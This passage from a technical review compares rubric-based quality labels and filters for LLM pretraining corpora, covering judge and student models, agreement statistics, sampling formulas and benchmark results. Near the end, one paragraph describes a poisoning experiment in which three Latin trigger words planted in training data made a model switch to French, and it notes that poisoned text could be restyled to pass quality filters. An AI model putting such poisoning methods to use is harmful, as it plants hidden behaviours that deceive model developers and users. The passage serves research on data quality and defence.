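| Broad subject | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Education level | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Bloom cognitive process | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Bloom knowledge domain | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Technical correctness | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
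| Average of all 12 fields | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

The 14-billion-parameter model labels subjects as well as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen but does far worse on reasoning depth, technical correctness and the Bloom fields. It was also among the weakest judges in JQL's test. DeepSeek-V3 did best overall, but it ran at a tenth of Qwen's speed on Essential AI's AMD processors, so Essential AI chose the 32-billion-parameter Qwen as the judge.

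The reference labels come from models, so a high kappa means only that models agree with one another. To defend this choice, Essential AI had six people label 1,150 pages by subject, page type, reasoning depth and education level, with three people labelling each half. Averaged over these four fields, kappa between two people ranged from 0.38 to 0.54, while kappa between a person and DeepSeek-V3 ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. Every person agreed more with the models than with the other people.

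This is what one would expect if people make scattered mistakes and a model usually gives the answer they tend to favor. It supports using models as a reference for those four fields, though the average combines reasoning depth with easier fields such as subject. Nobody compared the Bloom fields or technical correctness with human labels, and the judge agreed least with the reference models on technical correctness.

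Essential AI also wanted the fields to overlap as little as possible. It measured overlap with normalized mutual information, which is 0 if one field's label gives no information about another's and 1 if it determines the other. The judge's labels averaged 0.079 over pairs of fields. Labeling errors also lower this number, and random labels would score close to 0, so a low average is weak evidence of little overlap without the kappas.

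### A student that seems to beat its teacher

The judge labelled 104.6 million pages. Essential AI trained the student, a half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, on a sample of those pages totalling 82 billion tokens. A student trained on 12 billion tokens did about as well. Labelling the whole corpus took roughly 90,000 GPU-hours.

The student's kappa on reasoning depth is 0.87, although the judge it learned from had only 0.67. JQL's students also slightly outperformed their judges, but this gap is much larger, and the components of kappa may explain why. Raw agreement with the reference rose from 90% for the judge to 98% for the student, while the agreement expected by chance rose from 69% to 89%. Chance agreement rises when an annotator uses the most common values more often or adds a second label more often. Either change would make the student match the reference more often without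 necessarily making it better at telling pages apart.

Essential AI's filters use only the first label for reasoning depth and technical correctness, but kappa also counts a match on the second label. The student could therefore be less reliable in a filter than its kappa suggests.

### Filters written as queries

The subject labels are the easiest to test. Essential AI picked 42 mathematics websites by hand and found 16,199 of their pages in the judge-labelled sample. Selecting every page with the mathematics label recovered 98.0% of those pages and kept 0.5% of the sample. A simple fastText classifier had to keep 47.9% of the sample to recover as many.

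For the test runs, Essential AI trained models of 2.3 billion parameters on 320 billion tokens, then continued for 80 billion tokens on the text under test while lowering the learning rate to zero. The mathematics filter required the mathematics label, a suitable page type, at least basic reasoning and a correctness label of "highly correct" or better. The resulting model scored 21.3% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The score was 4.8% with the general *DataComp-LM* corpus, 14.6% with OpenWebMath, which was built with its own mathematics classifier, and 26.4% with Hugging Face's FineMath. Requiring the mathematics label may explain part of FineMath's lead, because only 61.9% of FineMath's pages carry it. The filter excludes the rest, many of which are about physics or economics.

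In medicine and in science and engineering, Essential AI tested each filter alone and combined with the *DataComp-LM* classifier. The results are accuracy on the matching parts of MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

| Text for the last 80 billion tokens | Medicine | Science and engineering |
|---|---|---|
| *DataComp-LM* corpus | 31.0% | 27.7% |
| Rival corpus (TheBlueScrubs; FineWeb-Edu) | 25.7% | 26.7% |
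| Label filter | 29.5% | 29.1% |
| Label filter and *DataComp-LM* classifier | 39.2% | 34.5% |

Selecting text by the labels alone made little difference, and in medicine the results were slightly worse than with the general corpus. The large gains came from also applying the single score. This suggests that the labels are more useful for narrowing a corpus to a subject than for replacing a general measure of quality.

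These runs also do not show which labels helped, because no run removed reasoning depth or technical correctness from a filter to measure its effect. The published code for the science and engineering filter uses reasoning depth only to exclude pages where the student could not determine it. Pages labeled "no reasoning" pass, although *Essential-Web v1.0* describes the filter as selecting documents that exhibit reasoning.

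### Two more fields from Amazon

A year later, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues at Amazon (2026) tested the fields one at a time in *Unlocking Latent Value*. They also added two fields, each with five ordered values and a sixth for pages the judge cannot place.

Timeliness measures how long a page stays useful. Stock prices and weather reports get 1 because they go out of date within hours or days, and quarterly reports get 2. Pages that mix dated and lasting content get 3, and general knowledge with a few dated details gets 4. Mathematics, scientific laws, historical facts and how-to guides get 5 ("completely evergreen").

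Cultural specificity runs from 1 for pages tied to one place, such as a local restaurant review, to 5 for pages that are the same everywhere, such as a proof.

Qwen2.5-32B labelled 14 million pages on the new fields, and the team used these pages to train Essential AI's student model further. The team also trained a much faster classifier, a small neural network that reads embeddings of a page's first 512 tokens. It matches the reference label less often than the larger student, by 2.1 percentage points for timeliness and 17.4 for the detailed page type. The opening of a page is usually enough to tell whether it is news, but not always what kind of page it is. The team does not report any comparison of the new labels with human judgement.

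The experiments used a private web corpus that Amazon had ranked with three classifiers, following the approach of Nemotron-CC, and divided into 200 buckets. The top tier is bucket 200, the middle tier is buckets 191 to 199, and the lower tier is buckets 150 to 190. The lower tier has about five times as many tokens as the middle tier. The paper presents the middle tier as text that ordinary pipelines neglect. But if Amazon's buckets are equal slices of the ranking, as Nvidia's are, buckets 191 to 200 together correspond to the single bucket that Nvidia labels high quality. Only the lower tier would then be text that Nvidia ranks below its best.

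### Timeliness alone

Keeping only completely evergreen pages lowered answer loss in every tier. Answer loss is lower when a model gives more probability to the correct answers on a benchmark. Evergreen pages from the middle tier also did better than the unfiltered top tier on reasoning and coding.

Varshney and colleagues explain this partly by reasoning depth. Intermediate or advanced reasoning accounts for 32.4% of the tokens in completely evergreen pages and only about 6% in the most time-sensitive ones. But the share is higher, at 40.1%, in the "predominantly evergreen" pages just below the top value, and about the same, at 31.9%, in pages with a timeliness of 3, so reasoning depth doesn't explain why the top value should be the best to select. The type of page may explain more. Tutorials and question-and-answer forums supply 36% of the tokens in completely evergreen pages but 11% in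 predominantly evergreen ones, and both often contain worked solutions like those in the benchmarks.

The researchers also tried a mixture with 75% of its tokens from completely evergreen pages. Compared with the unfiltered tier, it lowered the loss on Minerva-Math, a test of harder mathematics, by 7.8%, while evergreen pages alone lowered it by 11.8%. They conclude that even a little time-sensitive text does measurable harm, but simple dilution would give nearly the same result. Evergreen pages already make up 32.7% of the unfiltered tier, so the mixture goes 63% of the way from there to a purely evergreen selection. If the loss fell in proportion, the reduction would be 63% of 11.8%, or 7.4%.

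Selecting pages rated completely universal for cultural specificity also lowered the loss on mathematics and coding, but slightly raised it on MMLU, which includes law, social science and history.

### A search in two passes

The 14 fields each have several values, so developers could write far more filters than anyone could test. Varshney and colleagues searched in two passes, each with runs of 42.8 billion tokens.

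In the first pass, the researchers trained two models for each field value they tested, using only pages with that value, and compared them with models trained on the unfiltered middle tier. The best results came from completely evergreen pages, pages at high-school level or above, pages with at least intermediate reasoning, and pages with the Bloom values "apply" or "procedural". Time-sensitive pages hurt Minerva-Math performance the most.

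The Bloom results are the most surprising. Pages labeled "analyze" or "evaluate" did worse than the unfiltered tier, although the scheme ranks both labels above "apply". The researchers infer that text that applies a method is more valuable than theory. Four of their five benchmarks test mathematical problem-solving or programming, so the advantage may be specific to such tasks.

In the second pass, they combined the five best conditions into twelve filters with AND and OR. With AND, a page must meet every condition. With OR, one is enough. Three of the twelve are:

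- **AND:** high-school level or above, AND at least intermediate reasoning, AND completely evergreen.
- **Mixed:** completely evergreen, AND at least one of "apply", "procedural" and high-school level or above.
- **OR:** "apply" OR "procedural" OR completely evergreen.

The labels apply to six invented pages as follows. Numbers rise from the lowest value on each scale, so an education level of 2 is high school, a reasoning depth of 3 is intermediate and a timeliness of 5 is completely evergreen.

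| Page | Education level | Reasoning depth | Timeliness | Bloom fields | AND | Mixed | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University notes on enzymes | 3 | 4 | 5 | Analyze, conceptual | keep | keep | keep |
| Worked algebra exercise | 2 | 3 | 5 | Apply, procedural | keep | keep | keep |
| Guide to changing a bicycle tyre | 1 | 2 | 5 | Apply, procedural | discard | keep | keep |
| Children's lesson on evaporation | 1 | 3 | 5 | Understand, conceptual | discard | discard | keep |
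| Analysis of this year's budget | 3 | 4 | 2 | Evaluate, conceptual | discard | discard | discard |
| Football match report | 1 | 1 | 1 | Remember, factual | discard | discard | discard |

The three filters kept 10.3%, 23.3% and 42.5% of the text in Amazon's middle tier. The AND filter keeps the enzyme notes and drops the evaporation lesson, whereas FineWeb-Edu's rubric ranks the lesson above the notes. The AND filter also drops the budget analysis, which is demanding and well argued, only because it will soon be out of date.

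If each label wrongly fails a suitable page one time in ten, and the errors are independent, an AND filter with three conditions keeps only 0.9³, or 73%, of the suitable pages. An OR filter loses very few of them, but a single wrong label is enough to let a bad page in.

### What the best filter gained

The AND filter had the lowest average loss of the twelve, 10.8% below the unfiltered middle tier. Varshney and colleagues then tested it in progressively longer runs. The table shows the change in answer loss in the longest run, which used 56.6 billion tokens. The reasoning column averages GSM8K and Minerva-Math, and the coding column averages HumanEval and a similar test, MBPP. The entries in italics are calculated from the published losses.

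| Comparison | Reasoning | Coding | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered middle tier, against the same tier unfiltered | −12.1% | −9.5% | −2.0% |
| Filtered middle tier, against the unfiltered top tier | −6.7% | −13.7% | *+3.8%* |
| Filtered lower tier, against the same tier unfiltered | −22.3% | −19.5% | – |
| Filtered lower tier, against the unfiltered top tier | *+16%* | *−12%* | – |

Filtering clearly helps within a tier. Comparisons with the top tier need more care, because even before filtering, the middle tier's loss on coding was about 5% lower than the top tier's. The top tier is a weak source of text for coding, perhaps because classifiers of this kind undervalue pages about code, as Ma and colleagues found for the *DataComp-LM* classifier. On reasoning, the filtered lower tier still does much worse than the unfiltered top tier.

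A 12% lower answer loss also doesn't show how many more problems the model would solve. The team chose the filter from twelve candidates using the same five benchmarks on which it then reported the gains, which biases the results in the filter's favour. The ranking held in longer training runs, but these included no new benchmarks.

The paper reports that strict filters help mathematics and coding but hurt MMLU. Two strict filters that required evergreen pages with the Bloom value "apply" or "procedural" kept 9.0% and 10.8% of the text and raised the MMLU loss by 5.8% and 5.4%, respectively. But the winning AND filter kept 10.3% and lowered the MMLU loss by 1.8% at the same scale, so strictness alone can't explain the difference. The two filters probably hurt MMLU because a corpus made mostly of instructions and worked methods contains too few facts about history, law and society.

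### propella-1: eighteen properties in 57 languages

Essential-Web covers only English pages. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *PROPELLA-1*, describe three small models that label pages in 57 languages. The models, from the German company ellamind, have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and return 18 properties for each page:

- **Content:** completeness, the share of real content as opposed to menus, length, and a one-sentence description.
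- **Classification:** type of content, business sector and kind of technical material.
- **Quality:** writing quality, information density, educational value and reasoning.
- **Audience and purpose:** audience level, commercial bias and time-sensitivity.
- **Safety:** harmful content and personal information.
- **Geography:** the regions and countries that the page concerns.

Information density is close to knowledge density, although it ranks pages by how little padding and repetition they contain and doesn't count facts. Educational value and reasoning each have five named levels:

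| Educational value | Reasoning |
|---|---|
| High: teaches explicitly, building from basic to advanced | Analytical: arguments of several steps with intermediate conclusions |
| Moderate: some instruction, with examples | Explanatory: shows how or why something works |
| Basic: explains, but not as organised teaching | Basic: simple logical links |
| Minimal: informs without teaching | Minimal: describes what, rarely why |
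| None | None |

The rubric is about 8,000 words long and includes short series of questions for choosing a level. For reasoning, the first question is whether the page has a proof or an argument with intermediate claims, so the enzyme notes would count as analytical. For educational value, the first question is whether the page states learning goals or has a syllabus, and the enzyme notes have neither. They would probably be rated only "basic", because the rating depends on teaching features like these and not on how much a reader could learn.

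That question could cause the error that Wettig and colleagues found in their ratings. A university page that lists a course's aims and weekly topics has learning goals and a syllabus, so it would get "high" even if it taught nothing. The full definition also requires thorough explanations, but the shortcut doesn't. The reasoning rubric has a similar weakness, since five words such as "because" or "therefore" per 1,000 tokens are enough for at least "explanatory".

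Several large commercial models labelled the training pages with the full rubric, and the small models learned to apply it from a much shorter prompt. Idahl and colleagues tested the small models on 3,000 pages against labels from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The overall score averages agreement on 17 properties, leaving out the one-sentence description. For ordered properties it uses a kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so confusing "high" with "none" counts 16 times as much as confusing "high" with "moderate".

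The 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.779, higher than every general-purpose model in the comparison, including Gemini 3 Flash, though those models had not been trained on this task. The smallest model scored 0.729. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge that a student model trained on the labels of large models may share their mistakes, which such a test cannot reveal.

Essential-Web publishes labels for more than 3 billion pages. In a sample of 10,000 pages from each quality tier of Nemotron-CC, even the top tier contained marketing copy, padded text and incomplete pages. Essential-Web does not train a model on pages selected with the labels, so it is not known whether the labels improve training.

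### Labels on the German academic web

In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) applied the 4-billion-parameter model to web pages from German universities and other institutions that award doctorates, taken from 26 crawls between 2012 and 2025. After deduplication, the collection has 122 million documents and 314 billion tokens, and labelling it took about 2,000 GPU-hours.

German text labelled as academic research comes to 87.6 billion tokens, compared with 64.9 billion in the German parts of two much larger collections, FineWeb2 and Hugging Face's PDF corpus, combined.

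However, academic text is not necessarily educational. Only 8% of the German web pages have moderate or high educational value, the same share as in FineWeb2, and 13% are explanatory or analytical, compared with 17% in FineWeb2. University sites contain many staff lists and notices. Over the years of crawling, the operators also dropped hosts such as e-learning systems, where much teaching material would be. Across all languages, 38% of the PDFs have moderate or high educational value, compared with 7% of the web pages.

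Each document gets one label for its whole text. PDFs of more than 100 pages make up 3% of all PDFs but 41% of PDF tokens, so a single label can decide whether hundreds of pages enter a corpus.

The public release contains web addresses and labels but not the documents, because European copyright law leaves the right to redistribute them uncertain. A user queries the labels and downloads the matching documents. In a test in August 2026, 36% of the web pages and 40% of the PDFs were still available. Only 5% and 8%, respectively, yielded exactly the archived text, so some labels now describe a version of the page that no longer exists. The team has not checked the labels on this collection against human judgement or trained a model on any selection from it.

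## CuraWeb: nine scores in a company's pipeline

Essential-Web and RefinedGAW come with labels, and whoever uses the data does the selection. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) describes a corpus whose developers used such labels themselves at almost every stage. They work at Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery that also trains its own language models. The corpus holds 2 trillion tokens of English web text from Common Crawl's snapshots of 2013 to 2024.

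### Nine axes in one prompt

The judge, GPT-4o, grades all nine axes in a single answer and writes a reason for each before giving the grades. Wettig and colleagues had found that putting four questions in one prompt made the answers worse, though they used an older judge and pairs of texts. Eight axes run from 0 to 3, and safety is 0 or 1. In paraphrase, the ends of the scales are:

| Axis | Lowest grade | Highest grade | Role in the pipeline |
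|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Unreadable | Polished, no errors | Floor |
| Coherence | Ideas in random order | Ideas flow smoothly | Floor |
| Completeness | Major parts missing | Every necessary point covered in depth | Floor |
| Safety | Pornography, gambling, violence and the like | Mainly safe | Floor |
| Knowledge | Superficial or uninformative | Exceptional depth and originality | Sum |
| Educational value | Irrelevant to education, or promotional | Well suited to teaching, with clear reasoning | Sum |
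| Practical helpfulness | Nothing a reader could act on | Step-by-step instructions with examples | Sum |
| Reasoning | None, or fundamental errors | Rigorous and free of fallacies | Sum |
| Logicality | Contradictions or unsupported claims | Well-supported claims, no fallacies | None |

As in ODiS, the educational value score does not penalize text for being too difficult, and the knowledge grade depends more on depth and connected ideas than on the number of facts per word. A dense list of facts about warfarin would probably get a 1 or a 2 for knowledge.

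The reasoning axis mostly measures whether the reasoning is correct. A long argument with noticeable errors gets a 1, while a short, sound inference fits the description of a 2. The ODiS scale and the one by Pan and colleagues instead give higher scores to longer chains of reasoning. The top scores for reasoning and logicality have nearly the same description. Li and colleagues describe no filter or formula that uses logicality.

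### Scoring before cleaning

GPT-4o graded 500,000 pages, and a student model with 300 million parameters learned to reproduce the grades. The student also assigns each page to one of 26 broad topics and 105 narrower ones. Li and colleagues do not report how often it agrees with GPT-4o, but an earlier student model from Meituan gives some idea of the likely error. In *SampleMix*, Xi, Kong and colleagues (2025) trained that model to predict GPT-4o's total on a scale from 0 to 10. It matched GPT-4o's total exactly on 56% of test pages and was within a point on about 83%.

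Most developers score pages after applying rule-based filters. Meituan first removed only exact copies, spam sites and languages other than English, and its student model scored all 39.1 billion remaining pages. The topic labels could then be used to exempt pages from the rules. A common rule deletes any page on which fewer than 80% of the characters are letters, which removes garbled text but also pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues lowered that limit to 26%, dropped or loosened seven other rules, and let pages on mathematics, science and code skip the rules. The revised rules kept 87.3% of the pages, whereas the standard ones would have kept 32.6%.

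### Floors and sums

The pipeline drops any page whose grade for writing, coherence, completeness or safety is below the minimum for that axis, however high its other grades are. It adds up the grades for knowledge, educational value, practical helpfulness and reasoning into a "content value" from 0 to 12, so a high grade on one of these four axes can make up for a low grade on another.

Li and colleagues designed this split to correct SampleMix, which adds the scores for seven criteria into one total. With that total, a polished company profile could get four points for clarity, coherence, structure and accuracy, while rough but useful notes with one point each for accuracy, knowledge and logic would get only three. With floors, good presentation can get a page through the filter but can't raise its content value.

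The floors have a cost of their own. If a conversion error garbles the formulas in the enzyme notes and writing falls to 1, a floor of 2 deletes a page with a high content value. Whether CuraWeb does this is unknown, because Li and colleagues do not publish the floors. Their own measurements suggest that something of the kind may have happened:

| Stage | Pages left (billions) | Sum of the four average value grades | Topic entropy (bits) |
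|---|---|---|---|
| After the rules | 34.2 | 2.74 | 4.419 |
| After the floors | 23.3 | 1.91 | 4.428 |
| After removing near-copies of the wording | 8.0 | 1.75 | 4.427 |
| After removing near-copies of the meaning | 6.4 | 1.75 | 4.417 |
| After removing pages with a content value of 0 or 1 | – | 3.48 | 4.330 |
| After sampling | – | 4.40 | 4.295 |

The average value of a page fell by 30% when the floors were applied. It should have risen, since writing and knowledge are positively correlated. Li and colleagues describe quality as rising steadily through the pipeline, but they start the comparison after this drop and do not explain it. Judging by word counts in samples of 50 million pages, the pages that failed were nearly twice as long as those that passed. Perhaps long pages had more chances to contain a fault.

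The two jobs differ more clearly in the last column, topic entropy, which measures how evenly a corpus is spread over topics. The entropy is the sum of −p × log₂(p) over all topics, where p is the share of pages on a topic. It would be 0 if every page had the same topic and 4.70 if the 26 topics were equally common. The floors left the entropy almost unchanged. Selecting by content value lowered it, because knowledge and teaching are more common in some topics than in others.

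Li and colleagues' correlations do not support their claim that the axes are statistically independent, which is how they justify having so many. Writing and coherence correlate at 0.69, as do knowledge and reasoning, and logicality correlates with writing at 0.66. Only practical helpfulness and educational value, which correlates with the others at 0.14 to 0.34, come close to independence. Pages strong in knowledge are usually strong in reasoning too, so summing the scores gives what those two have in common twice the weight of educational value or helpfulness.

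### Mixing value with variety

The ODiS experiments on top-scored text suggest that a corpus of only the highest-value pages would be narrow, so the last step also rewards variety. Li and colleagues sort the 6.4 billion pages into about 49,000 clusters by embedding. A page's diversity score is the spread of its cluster multiplied by the cluster's distance from the others, so pages in a tight cluster of near-identical lessons get a low score.

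With the content value q and the diversity score d both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a page's combined score is

s = 0.6q + 0.4d.

The scores s are rescaled in turn to run from 0 to 1, giving x, and the chance of drawing a page is proportional to

xⁿ × σ(k(x − a)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The power n widens the gap between good and mediocre pages. The second factor acts as a soft threshold, close to 1 for scores well above a and close to 0 for scores well below it. A larger k makes the change more abrupt. Li and colleagues do not give their values of n, k and a. The example below assumes n = 2, k = 10 and a = 0.4, and that s already runs from 0 to 1 across the corpus, so x equals s. The three pages, their grades and their diversity scores are invented.

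| | Enzyme notes | Guide to changing a bicycle tyre | Album review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Educational value | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Practical helpfulness | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reasoning | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Content value | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| q, rescaled from the range 2–12 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| d | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| s = 0.6q + 0.4d | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| x² | 0.250 | 0.314 | 0.068 |
| Soft threshold | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.198 |
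| Product | 0.183 | 0.261 | 0.013 |
| Relative chance | 40% | 57% | 3% |

The tyre guide overtakes the enzyme notes because the notes are in a crowded cluster. The soft threshold nearly eliminates the album review, which would have an 11% chance with the power alone. SampleMix uses exp(s / temperature) instead, as QuRating does. At SampleMix's temperature of 0.2, the three chances would be 38%, 51% and 11%.

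The weights matter even more than the rule. Xi and colleagues put 0.8 on diversity and 0.2 on quality. With those weights the enzyme notes would score 0.30 and the album review 0.42, so the review would be more likely to be chosen. Meituan moved a long way towards quality between the two projects, but Li and colleagues report no runs with weights other than 0.6 and 0.4.

### The test runs

For the main comparison, Li and colleagues trained a model from scratch on 200 billion tokens from each of five corpora. They give its size as 3 billion parameters, but the settings in their appendix, such as 32 layers and a width of 4,096, imply about 8 billion. Dolma 3 is the corpus behind *Olmo 3*. The GSM8K results use a cleaned version of the school word problems. The column for the other seven tests is calculated from the published results.

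| Corpus | GSM8K | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Other seven tests | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 8.19% | 47.16% | 14.90% | 58.63% | 48.07% |
| *DataComp-LM* | 3.72% | 39.15% | 11.11% | 58.36% | 46.25% |
| Nemotron-CC | 2.56% | 36.25% | 10.04% | 58.35% | 45.73% |
| Dolma 3 | 3.80% | 40.56% | 12.08% | 56.65% | 45.30% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 3.64% | 28.02% | 9.20% | 57.38% | 44.26% |

CuraWeb's lead of 1.82 points over *DataComp-LM* comes almost entirely from GSM8K, MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro. On the other seven tests the two are level overall, though CuraWeb scores 2.6 points lower on WinoGrande, a test of common sense. The eight-point gain on MMLU is still large, and knowledge is one of the things the content value is meant to select.

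After a trillion training tokens, CuraWeb's lead over *DataComp-LM* was 1.95 points. Li and colleagues take the steady margin as a sign that CuraWeb's variety protects it from the diminishing returns of repeated text. But the public *DataComp-LM* corpus is several times larger than a trillion tokens, so a run of that length would not have to repeat any of it. Each result also comes from a single training run.

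In the tests of individual steps, drawing pages uniformly instead of by the formula made the model worse, and so did leaving in pages with near-identical meaning. The new rules and floors did no better than purely rule-based filtering but kept about twice as much text. No run replaced the floors with a plain sum of all the axes, so the division into two jobs has not been tested separately.

### The best pages and the weakest corpus

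Li and colleagues also computed their own scores for samples of 50 million pages from each rival corpus. The composite score combines the value axes. The number of topics is 2 raised to the entropy, which is the number of equally common topics that would have the same entropy.

| Corpus | Composite score | Topic entropy | Equivalent number of topics | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.610 | 3.733 | 13 | 44.26% |
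| CuraWeb | 0.521 | 4.295 | 20 | 48.07% |
| Dolma 3 | 0.457 | 4.086 | 17 | 45.30% |
| *DataComp-LM* | 0.448 | 4.308 | 20 | 46.25% |
| Nemotron-CC | 0.392 | 4.380 | 21 | 45.73% |

FineWeb-Edu has the best pages by Meituan's rubric. It leads on educational value, as expected of a corpus selected for it, but also on knowledge and reasoning. (The paper's text ranks CuraWeb first for knowledge, but its table has FineWeb-Edu ahead, 1.387 to 1.164.) FineWeb-Edu also has the narrowest range of topics, with science and health making up 37% of its pages. The model trained on it was the weakest, so the average grade of the pages doesn't by itself determine how good a corpus is.

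This is the paper's most useful result for anyone choosing a rubric, but the narrow range of topics may not be the whole cause. Su and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu consists mostly of near-duplicates, so a random 200 billion tokens would include a lot of repetition. FineWeb-Edu's last place also depends on MMLU, where it scored just above guessing. Without that test, Dolma 3 would be last by a small margin. Nemotron-CC has the most varied topics but came third, so variety alone doesn't explain the order.

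### Scores in other developers' models

Meituan had used the earlier method, SampleMix, in its own model. According to the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), the company mixed general text by SampleMix's quality and diversity scores, then used topic and style labels to reduce the share of advertising, sport and recruitment text and increase the share of science. In preliminary experiments, cutting general text abruptly made the model temporarily worse, so the company raised the share of reasoning-heavy text in steps.

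Alibaba graded text at a larger scale, and its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes labels for educational value, field, domain and safety on more than 30 trillion tokens. The developers used small proxy models to tune the mixture by document instead of by source. The report omits both the rubric and the results of those experiments, so outsiders cannot tell how much the educational label contributed. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists educational value and information density among the aims of its quality filter, which is followed by a separate score for difficulty. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes sorting pages into groups by their combination of quality, knowledge density, difficulty, style and domain, instead of using a single total, and changing the mixture of groups during training.

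Other developers control the mix of topics separately from quality. For *Olmo 3*, the Allen Institute for AI sorted its web pages into 24 topics and ranked the pages within each topic into 20 quality tiers. It used small proxy models to set each topic's share, so a quality score that favored science could not change the mix. Pages in the best tiers could appear up to seven times. The quality score came from a classifier trained on reference texts, but the institute took its mathematics pages from FineMath and its code from a GitHub collection filtered for educational value, both selected with rubric-based scores.

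Nvidia balances diversity and quality over the course of training. Its *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) all draw on the quality groups from Nemotron-CC. Nvidia trained Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens from a mixture chosen for diversity, then on 5 trillion from one chosen for quality. Web pages and their rewritten versions supplied about 49% of the first mixture and 38% of the second.

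Strict quality filters can also throw away rare facts. For *GLM-4.5* (2025), the Chinese company Zhipu AI discarded the web pages with the lowest quality scores and trained on the highest-scoring group more than three times. For *GLM-5* (2026), the company added a "World Knowledge" classifier, trained on Wikipedia entries and pages labelled by a language model, to recover useful pages from the medium-to-low-quality groups. This resembles CuraWeb's separation of content from presentation, since a badly presented page can still contain rare knowledge.

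A judge model's licence can matter as much as its accuracy. In *LLM-jp-4*, a paper on a family of Japanese models, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) could not use FineWeb-Edu because Llama 3 had graded its pages and Meta's licence puts conditions on models trained with Llama's output. They ran the same prompt with Qwen3-32B, trained a new student model on the results, and used it to score all 24.5 billion pages of FineWeb in a day and a half on 128 GPUs.

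The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the company Reflection, gives the most detailed evidence from a large model. Reflection first tested public classifiers on a small set of pages that its developers had labelled good or bad by hand. It measured AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing gives 0.5. FineWeb-Edu's student scored 0.52 and the *DataComp-LM* classifier 0.65. The set was deliberately difficult and included well-written pages on taboo subjects, so the scores partly reflect disagreement over what counts as good.

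Reflection then wrote its own prompt, which asks for a verdict of keep or discard. The judge reached a kappa of 0.82 against the hand labels, and a student trained on its verdicts had an AUC of 0.91. Models trained on English web text ranked by this student predicted unseen web pages as well as models trained with 1.35 times the computation on the *DataComp-LM* ranking. The comparison measured text prediction, not exam performance.

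Reflection also tested how strict the selection should be. It split the web pages into 20 tiers and trained models of increasing size on the best few. The top three tiers worked best for the smallest model and the top six for the largest. The final model would train for much longer than any of these, so Reflection kept the top nine tiers, or 45% of the web tokens, and repeated the better tiers more often. Nearly all published thresholds, including FineWeb-Edu's, come from models at the small end of that range.

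## Tests of what the scores reward: rewritten pages and leaked exam questions

When a filter raises exam scores in a test run, it may have selected pages that teach more, or only pages that look more like an encyclopedia or an exam. To tell these apart, researchers can change a page's style while keeping its content, or hide exam questions in a corpus and see how high the classifiers rank them.

### The same facts in the style of Wikipedia

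For *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random FineWeb pages and had Qwen2.5-72B rewrite each one as a Wikipedia article. They instructed it to keep every fact, date and name, add nothing new, and stay within 10% of the original length. Three student models then scored both versions. One was FineWeb-Edu's student, and the other two were the Nemotron-CC students trained on the grades of Mixtral and Nemotron-4.

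| Student | Average score, original | Average score, rewritten | Pages newly reaching 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC (Mixtral) | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC (Nemotron-4) | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The 6% for FineWeb-Edu comes from the body of the paper. The abstract gives about 7%, which may be the Mixtral student's figure attached to the wrong classifier. Either figure is large, because FineWeb-Edu's student gave a 3 or more to only 7.5% of its held-out pages, and another 6% would nearly double the number that pass. The net change is probably smaller, because some pages must also fall below the threshold after rewriting, and the paper does not count those.

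In three printed examples, rewriting raised the scores of two low-scoring pages and barely changed that of a high-scoring one. The first page is a review of a cup of tea, whose writer put chocolate chips in the cup and found the last sips sweeter. The rewritten version has a heading and calls the writer "the user", and its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3. The second, a blogger's invitation to answer a haiku in the comments, rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The third, which describes a worksheet on binary code for teachers, went from 4.17 to 4.15. Its original score is odd, since the page lists classroom uses for the worksheet but doesn't explain binary code. It probably scored well for mentioning teaching, like the pages about schools that QuRating overrated.

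Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the test by subject, with 20,000 pages from each of 26 categories. Rewritten pages scored higher on average in every category. In books and literature, roughly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median original. The original pages' scores also varied by subject, with science among the highest, so a threshold of 3 or 4 heavily favours some subjects. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* finds FineWeb-Edu skewed towards science and technology, health and history, much as Penedo and colleagues' own topic analysis did. Favouring certain subjects is easier to defend than favouring a style, because a science page is more likely than a film review to teach something on a school curriculum, but it still hurts a developer whose users care about films.

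Someone could also exploit the preference for style by reformatting planted text so that it passes the filter. Very little planted text may be enough to affect a model. In *GAPERON*, a report on French and English models from the research institute Inria, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) added 25,600 samples to the training data, each with three Latin words followed by a switch from English to French. The model with 8 billion parameters was trained on each sample once among 4 trillion tokens, and afterwards the words made it switch to French in 98.9% of tests. Because the samples were added directly to the training data, the experiment does not show whether such text would pass a quality filter.

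### What the human grades can and cannot show

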